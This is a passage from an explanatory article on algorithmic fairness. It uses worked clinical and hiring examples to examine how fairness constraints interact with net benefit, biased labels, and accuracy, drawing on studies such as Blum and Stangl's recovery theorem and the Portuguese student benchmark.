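| | Group 1, one threshold | Group 1, equal opportunity | Group 0, one threshold | Group 0, equal opportunity |
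|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20% | 26.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 92.9% | 84% | 92.9% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 53.8% | 52% | 66.8% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 400 | 397.2 | 112.5 | 106.9 |

With the constraint, the classifier finds 22 more cases per 1,000 patients in group 0 but also raises 111 more false alarms. The clinic accepts four false alarms for each additional case found, so 22 cases would justify only 88. By that standard, group 0 is worse off, even though its true positive rate has risen.

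A 2022 study by Pfohl and other researchers, reviewed in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compared methods by net benefit. Some methods penalized poor performance in the worst-served group during training, while others trained an ordinary model and adjusted its thresholds afterwards. The researchers advised against changing the training objective, because methods that do so "typically do not improve model performance or confer greater net benefit".

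**The case for constraints.** Kurian and colleagues point to studies of chest X-rays in which models had similar AUROC for Black and white patients. But at a single shared threshold, the models missed more sick Black patients, which can delay their treatment, and raised more false alarms among white patients. A hospital can check for this difference by comparing true positive rates, without first agreeing how many false alarms are as bad as a missed case.

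Calibration alone is also too weak a standard. Suppose 8% of a group has a disease and a model gives every member a score of 8%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a clinic that acts only on scores of 10% or higher would never find a case in that group. Requiring equal true positive rates would expose the problem.

Unequal error rates are harder to interpret. In the table above, one threshold gives group 1 higher true positive and false positive rates even though every score is correct. The pattern in the X-ray studies could therefore come from differences in prevalence, from scores that understate the risk for Black patients, or from both. A hospital can investigate by checking patients who score close to its threshold. If about 20% of patients who score 20% are sick in every group, the scores are correct at that point. If 35% are sick in one group, the model understates that group's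 risk, and the hospital would find more cases and raise the group's net benefit by correcting its scores.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) takes a position between the two. It calculates each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and aims to raise the net benefit of the group with the lowest. This measure would show that the model with identical scores is useless, because that model adds no benefit for that group.

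How much each group gains from the model depends on what the clinic did before. If the clinic in the table had previously treated everyone, net benefit would have been 375 per 1,000 patients in group 1 and 62.5 in group 0. Using the model with one threshold for both groups adds 25 per 1,000 in group 1 and 50 in group 0. Group 0 has the lower net benefit but gains more from the model, mainly because treating everyone causes more false alarms when fewer people are sick.

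If a hospital can treat everyone who would benefit, choosing the best available model for each group raises both the total net benefit and the lowest group's net benefit. If capacity is limited, the hospital has to decide how much total benefit to give up to help the group that benefits least. Suppose it can treat only 30% of patients and the two groups are the same size. Treating the patients at highest risk gives a net benefit of 356 per 1,000 in group 1 and 24 in group 0, an average of 190. Giving each group the same share of places raises group 0 to 84 but lowers group 1 to 244 and the average to 164.

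Net benefit also assumes that finding a case helps the patient equally in every group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that better scores do not necessarily mean better health, because patients differ in their access to care and in how they respond to treatment. A model could find every sick patient in two groups and still widen the health gap between them if one group had to wait longer for treatment.

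## When the recorded labels are biased

Studies of fairness constraints almost always measure accuracy against recorded labels, which can differ from the outcome that matters. Police data, for example, contain arrests rather than crimes. Health systems often use spending as a proxy for illness, but people with poor access to care spend less than equally ill people with good access. If the labels undercount positives in one group, a constrained classifier may lose measured accuracy partly because it no longer reproduces that bias. The same constraint can raise accuracy when it is measured against the true labels.

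### A hiring example with two sets of labels

An employer has 500 applicants in group A and 500 in group B. In each group, 300 people have strong test results, of whom 80% are qualified, and 200 have weak results, of whom 20% are qualified. The training labels come from past managers, who recorded half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

| | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
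|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong results | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Group A, weak results | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, strong results | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| Group B, weak results | 200 | 40 | 20 |

The managers labeled only 40% of group B's strong applicants as qualified, so the most accurate classifier on those labels rejects everyone in group B. Equal opportunity rules this out. The most accurate classifier that satisfies it selects the strong applicants in both groups, which gives a true positive rate of 85.7% in each (240/280 in group A and 120/140 in group B).

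| Classifier tuned on the recorded labels | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76% | 62% |
| Equal opportunity | 70% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | 65% | 75% |

An employer with only the recorded labels would report that equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 6 points, when it raises accuracy on the true labels by 18 points. The constraint changes 300 decisions, all about strong applicants in group B. On the recorded labels, 120 of the new decisions are right and 180 are wrong, a net loss of 60. On the true labels, 240 are right and 60 are wrong, a net gain of 180. The results differ because the managers mislabelled 120 of these strong applicants, and selecting each of them counts as an error on the recorded labels but as a correct decision on the true labels.

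A smaller bias might not have changed any decisions. If managers mislabel a share ν of a group's qualified people at random, a person with a true score of η has a recorded score of η(1 − ν). The classifier selects people in that group only if η is above 1 / (2(1 − ν)). When ν is 20%, this threshold is 62.5%, and strong applicants would still be selected. The classifier starts rejecting them once ν exceeds 37.5%, which raises the threshold above 80%.

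### When equal opportunity recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved when training on biased labels with an equal-opportunity constraint gives the most accurate classifier on the true labels. The hiring example follows their model, which assumes that:

- the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate, e, in both
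- its errors are spread evenly, so everyone it selects has the same chance of being positive, and so does everyone it rejects
- the data on group A are correct
- a fixed share ν of group B's positives have negative labels, whatever their other characteristics
- group B's positives and negatives may also be missing from the data at fixed rates
- the training data are unlimited, and the classifier can use group membership or infer it

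The first two assumptions imply equal base rates.

Mislabelling at random leaves the true positive rate unchanged, because the people still recorded as positive are a random sample of the true positives. The best classifier therefore satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data too. Rejecting everyone in group B also lowers accuracy more under the constraint, because the classifier would then have to reject everyone in group A, where the labels are correct.

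Let s be group B's share of the population, and let k₊ and k₋ be the shares of its positives and negatives that remain in the data. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if both of these hold:

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s[(1 − e)k₊(1 − 2ν) − e·k₋] > 0

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s[(1 − e)k₋ − e·k₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition means that, on the biased data, the best classifier has a lower error than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it has a lower error than selecting everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias in the model if group B is at most a third of the population and e is below 1/4, or if group B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below 1/3.

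The method can fail badly with larger groups or noisier labels. In the hiring example, where s is 1/2 and e is 0.2, the first condition holds only when ν is below 75%. If managers mislabelled 80% of group B's qualified people, the most accurate classifier with equal opportunity on the recorded labels would reject all 1,000 applicants. Its true accuracy would be 44%, compared with 62% without the constraint.

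Equalized odds does not recover the best classifier from mislabelled data. In the example, that classifier has a false positive rate of 27% in both groups on the true labels. On the recorded labels, its rate in group B is 50%, because many of its correct selections there count as false positives. Equalizing the recorded rates means adding random errors in group A. The result is still 75% accurate on the true labels, so a constraint can be better than no constraint even if it doesn't produce the best classifier.

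Demographic parity fails when records are missing. If half of each group is positive but half of group B's positives are absent from the data, a classifier that predicts every label correctly selects 50% of group A and only a third of the people recorded in group B, so parity excludes it. Blum and Stangl conclude that parity is also inadequate under label bias, but their counterexample depends on the missing records. Changing labels alone does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still selects equal shares of both groups, as in the hiring example.

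One version of reweighting equalizes base rates by changing only the weight of group B's recorded positives. This works when the only bias is missing positives or mislabelled positives, but it can fail when biases are combined. For example, if a quarter of group B is positive, half of those people have negative labels and two-thirds of the true negatives are missing, the recorded base rate is still a quarter. If group A's recorded base rate is also a quarter, reweighting changes nothing despite the wrong labels.

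Even the result for mislabelling alone depends on the model. *How to be fair?* (2024) predicts that the standard form of reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias, and finds that pattern in earlier simulations. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any data distribution and any type of classifier, provided that the most accurate classifier of that type is already fair on the true data and is robust in a sense the proof defines.

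### Simulated label and selection bias

*How to be fair?* re-examined the simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019). Wick and colleagues generated data with known true labels, added bias, and trained classifiers on the result. Their main assumption, often called "we're all equal", is that the true label is statistically independent of the protected attribute. They measured fairness by the ratio of selection rates and performance by a weighted F1 score covering both classes, and repeated each experiment ten times.

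In one study, fairer classifiers sometimes had a lower F1 when scored on the biased labels. When scored on the true labels, they did better than an ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

They then repeated the test on COMPAS, treating the recorded rearrests as the truth and adding artificial label bias. In one version they removed some defendants so that the groups had equal base rates, and fairness again improved F1 on the original labels. In another they kept the real difference in base rates, and fairness lowered F1 when the added bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large.

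Selection bias was harder to correct. Wick and colleagues made positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data but kept the test data representative. A fairness penalty and reweighting both equalized rates in a training sample where too few of the protected group were positive, so they favoured that group on the test data. F1 fell as the selection bias increased.

A third method avoided this by measuring the gap on a separate, unlabelled sample. It added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average scores in that sample, and kept selection rates nearly equal at every level of selection bias. But the unlabelled sample was constructed to be representative. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called this a critical limitation and objected that all the experiments used synthetic data.

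### Ideal distributions

The inputs can also be biased when the labels are correct. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) assume that historical disadvantage makes one group's inputs less informative. They also assume that data is unlimited and that half of each group is positive.

In one example, unqualified people in the privileged group average 0 on an exam, and qualified people average 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. Scores in each of these four sets have a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate pass marks are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other.

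| | Privileged group | Other group, best pass mark | Other group, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Qualified people who fail | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Unqualified people who pass | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Lowering the second group's pass mark to 2 satisfies equal opportunity without changing decisions for the privileged group, but it reduces accuracy in the second group by 2.4 points. Dutta and colleagues construct an "ideal" distribution for the second group, in which unqualified members score 0 on average instead of 1. Under that distribution, a pass mark of 2 would be the most accurate and would still satisfy equal opportunity.

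They prove that such an ideal distribution always exists when the privileged group's outcomes are easier to predict. They measure predictability with Chernoff information, which approximates how low the best classifier's error can be, with higher values meaning lower error. Here it is 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the other.

The construction works whatever makes one group harder to predict, even if a disease simply has vaguer symptoms in that group, so the theorem does not show that the ideal distribution describes anyone's real ability. Dutta and colleagues also note that the ideal distribution is not unique, so choosing one requires further assumptions. Their more practical result is that collecting another input makes a group's outcomes easier to predict exactly when that input carries information about the label that the existing inputs lack.

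### Tests on data with two sets of labels

A direct test needs real data with both biased and more reliable labels, and such data is rare. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created such a dataset from records of Portuguese secondary-school students. The more reliable label is whether a student passed an exam. For the biased label, they asked people to predict each student's grade from a short profile, and expected these predictions to underestimate boys.

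In the experiment described in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), each profile had eight characteristics besides the student's name, which indicated sex. Some participants first saw statistics or example students suggesting that boys do worse, so the experiment deliberately strengthened the stereotype. In the table, a predicted grade of at least 10 out of 20 counts as a pass.

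| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 (84.3%) | 346 (80.8%) |
| Predicted to pass | 375 (87.6%) | 311 (72.7%) |
| Passed, but predicted to fail | 42 of 361 (11.6%) | 79 of 346 (22.8%) |
| Failed, but predicted to pass | 56 of 67 (83.6%) | 44 of 82 (53.7%) |

The participants widened the gap from 3.5 to 14.9 points. Their errors do not fit Blum and Stangl's model, in which only one group's positives are mislabeled, because they mislabeled both positives and negatives of both sexes.

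Defrance and colleagues trained ten fairness methods, each at several strengths, on the predicted labels of these 856 students and averaged the results over five random splits. Greater fairness came with lower accuracy when they scored the results on the predicted labels, but with higher accuracy when they used the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased predicted labels tended to do worse on the exam results, so choosing a method by its measured loss of accuracy could mean choosing the wrong one.

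The students' high pass rate may explain part of the improvement. Predicting that everyone passes gives equal selection rates and is right for 82.6% of students, while the participants' predictions were right for only 74.2%. A fairness method that predicts a pass for more boys therefore gives most of them the correct label, even if it is no better at identifying which boys will pass. The sample is also small. At 80% accuracy, a test on all 856 students would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the margin for each split would be larger because only some of the students were tested.

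In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) later ran an experiment with more data but artificial bias. They started with two versions of the same student data and two sets of online-course records, each with more than 7,000 students, and treated the original labels as fair. To add label bias, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the disadvantaged group's grades, added random noise, and applied the pass mark again. At an intensity of 0.2, each boy in the school data lost about 2 points out of 20.

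They trained three types of model on the biased data, with and without eight pre- and post-processing methods, and found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the original labels. Label bias distorted measured accuracy and equalized odds but not the gap in selection rates, which depends only on the decisions. Selection bias distorted all of their measures, though generally by less. How well each fairness method worked depended on the type of bias.

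Legast and colleagues chose datasets in which the two sexes' original pass rates differed by at most 5.7 percentage points. Demographic parity should reduce accuracy only slightly on those original labels, so the experiment shows that constraints can undo bias added to labels, but not how often real labels are biased. Lenders objects that such simulations usually change labels without regard to people's other characteristics, and that the "we're all equal" assumption is often unrealistic.

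### The same data with correct labels

Suppose the managers in the hiring example made no mistakes, and only 140 of the 500 people in group B are qualified. The data would be the same, with 120 qualified people among group B's strong applicants and 20 among its weak ones. Equal opportunity would still select the strong applicants in both groups, but it would now lower true accuracy from 76% to 70%.

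No analysis of those 1,000 records can determine which account is right. Testing on held-out records does not help, because they have the same labels. The effect of the constraint depends on how many of the 180 strong applicants recorded as unqualified in group B are in fact qualified:

| Mislabelled strong applicants, out of 180 | Effect of equal opportunity on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 points |
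| 30 | 0 |
| 60 | +6 points |
| 120 | +18 points |

The main objection to dismissing a measured loss of accuracy as an effect of biased labels is that the theorems and simulations assume the best classifier is fair, or nearly fair, on the true labels. When base rates differ and the labels are correct, demographic parity usually reduces accuracy, and correcting labels cannot recover the loss. Wick and colleagues accept this and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumptions fit a particular problem.

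The assumption that groups have equal true rates is more plausible for some outcomes than others. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that some crimes occur at similar rates across groups with very different arrest rates. The assumption would be poor for fluid around the lungs, which was much more common among older patients than younger ones in the chest X-ray data described earlier.

### How to find out which case applies

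Two classifiers can differ in accuracy only on the people they treat differently, so an auditor does not have to check every label. In the hiring example, the auditor would only need to properly assess a random sample of the 180 strong group B applicants whom managers recorded as unqualified. The constraint raises accuracy if more than one in six of the 180 is qualified, which corresponds to 10 people in a sample of 60. If the managers had mislabelled half of the qualified people, about 40 of the 60 would be qualified, so even a small audit would show that the constraint raises accuracy. If the labels may contain errors in both directions, the auditor should also sample people recorded as qualified.

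The audit requires a better measure of the outcome than the original label:

| Recorded label | Outcome of interest | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | New offence | Compare arrest rates with surveys of offending or victimization |
| Health spending or visits | Illness | Compare test results for patients with the same recorded spending |
| Past hiring decision | Ability to do the job | Hire a random sample of people the classifier would reject |
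| Repayment by approved borrowers | Repayment by all applicants | Approve a random sample of refused applicants |

The label is biased if two groups with the same recorded value have different true outcomes. For example, if Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same spending, spending understates Black patients' illness. If the true outcomes match at every recorded value, label bias is unlikely to explain the accuracy lost under the fairness constraint. Missing records require a different check, such as comparing the dataset's mix of groups and outcomes with a representative survey.

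The better measure can also be biased. People may not report their own offences honestly, and exam scores can reflect who could afford a tutor. Lenders warns that the student data can show whether a method corrects prejudiced predictions, but not whether it makes up for unequal opportunities to prepare.

Defrance and colleagues consider the Folktables data free of label bias, though not of other biases, so biased labels probably do not explain the accuracy lost there. They may explain some of the loss on COMPAS, where the labels miss every offence that did not lead to an arrest within two years. Without a separate measure of offending by group, nobody can say how much of that loss is real. A study can still report its break-even point, the share of changed decisions that would have to involve a wrong label for the constraint to cause no real loss of accuracy. In the hiring example, that is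 30 of 300, or 10%.
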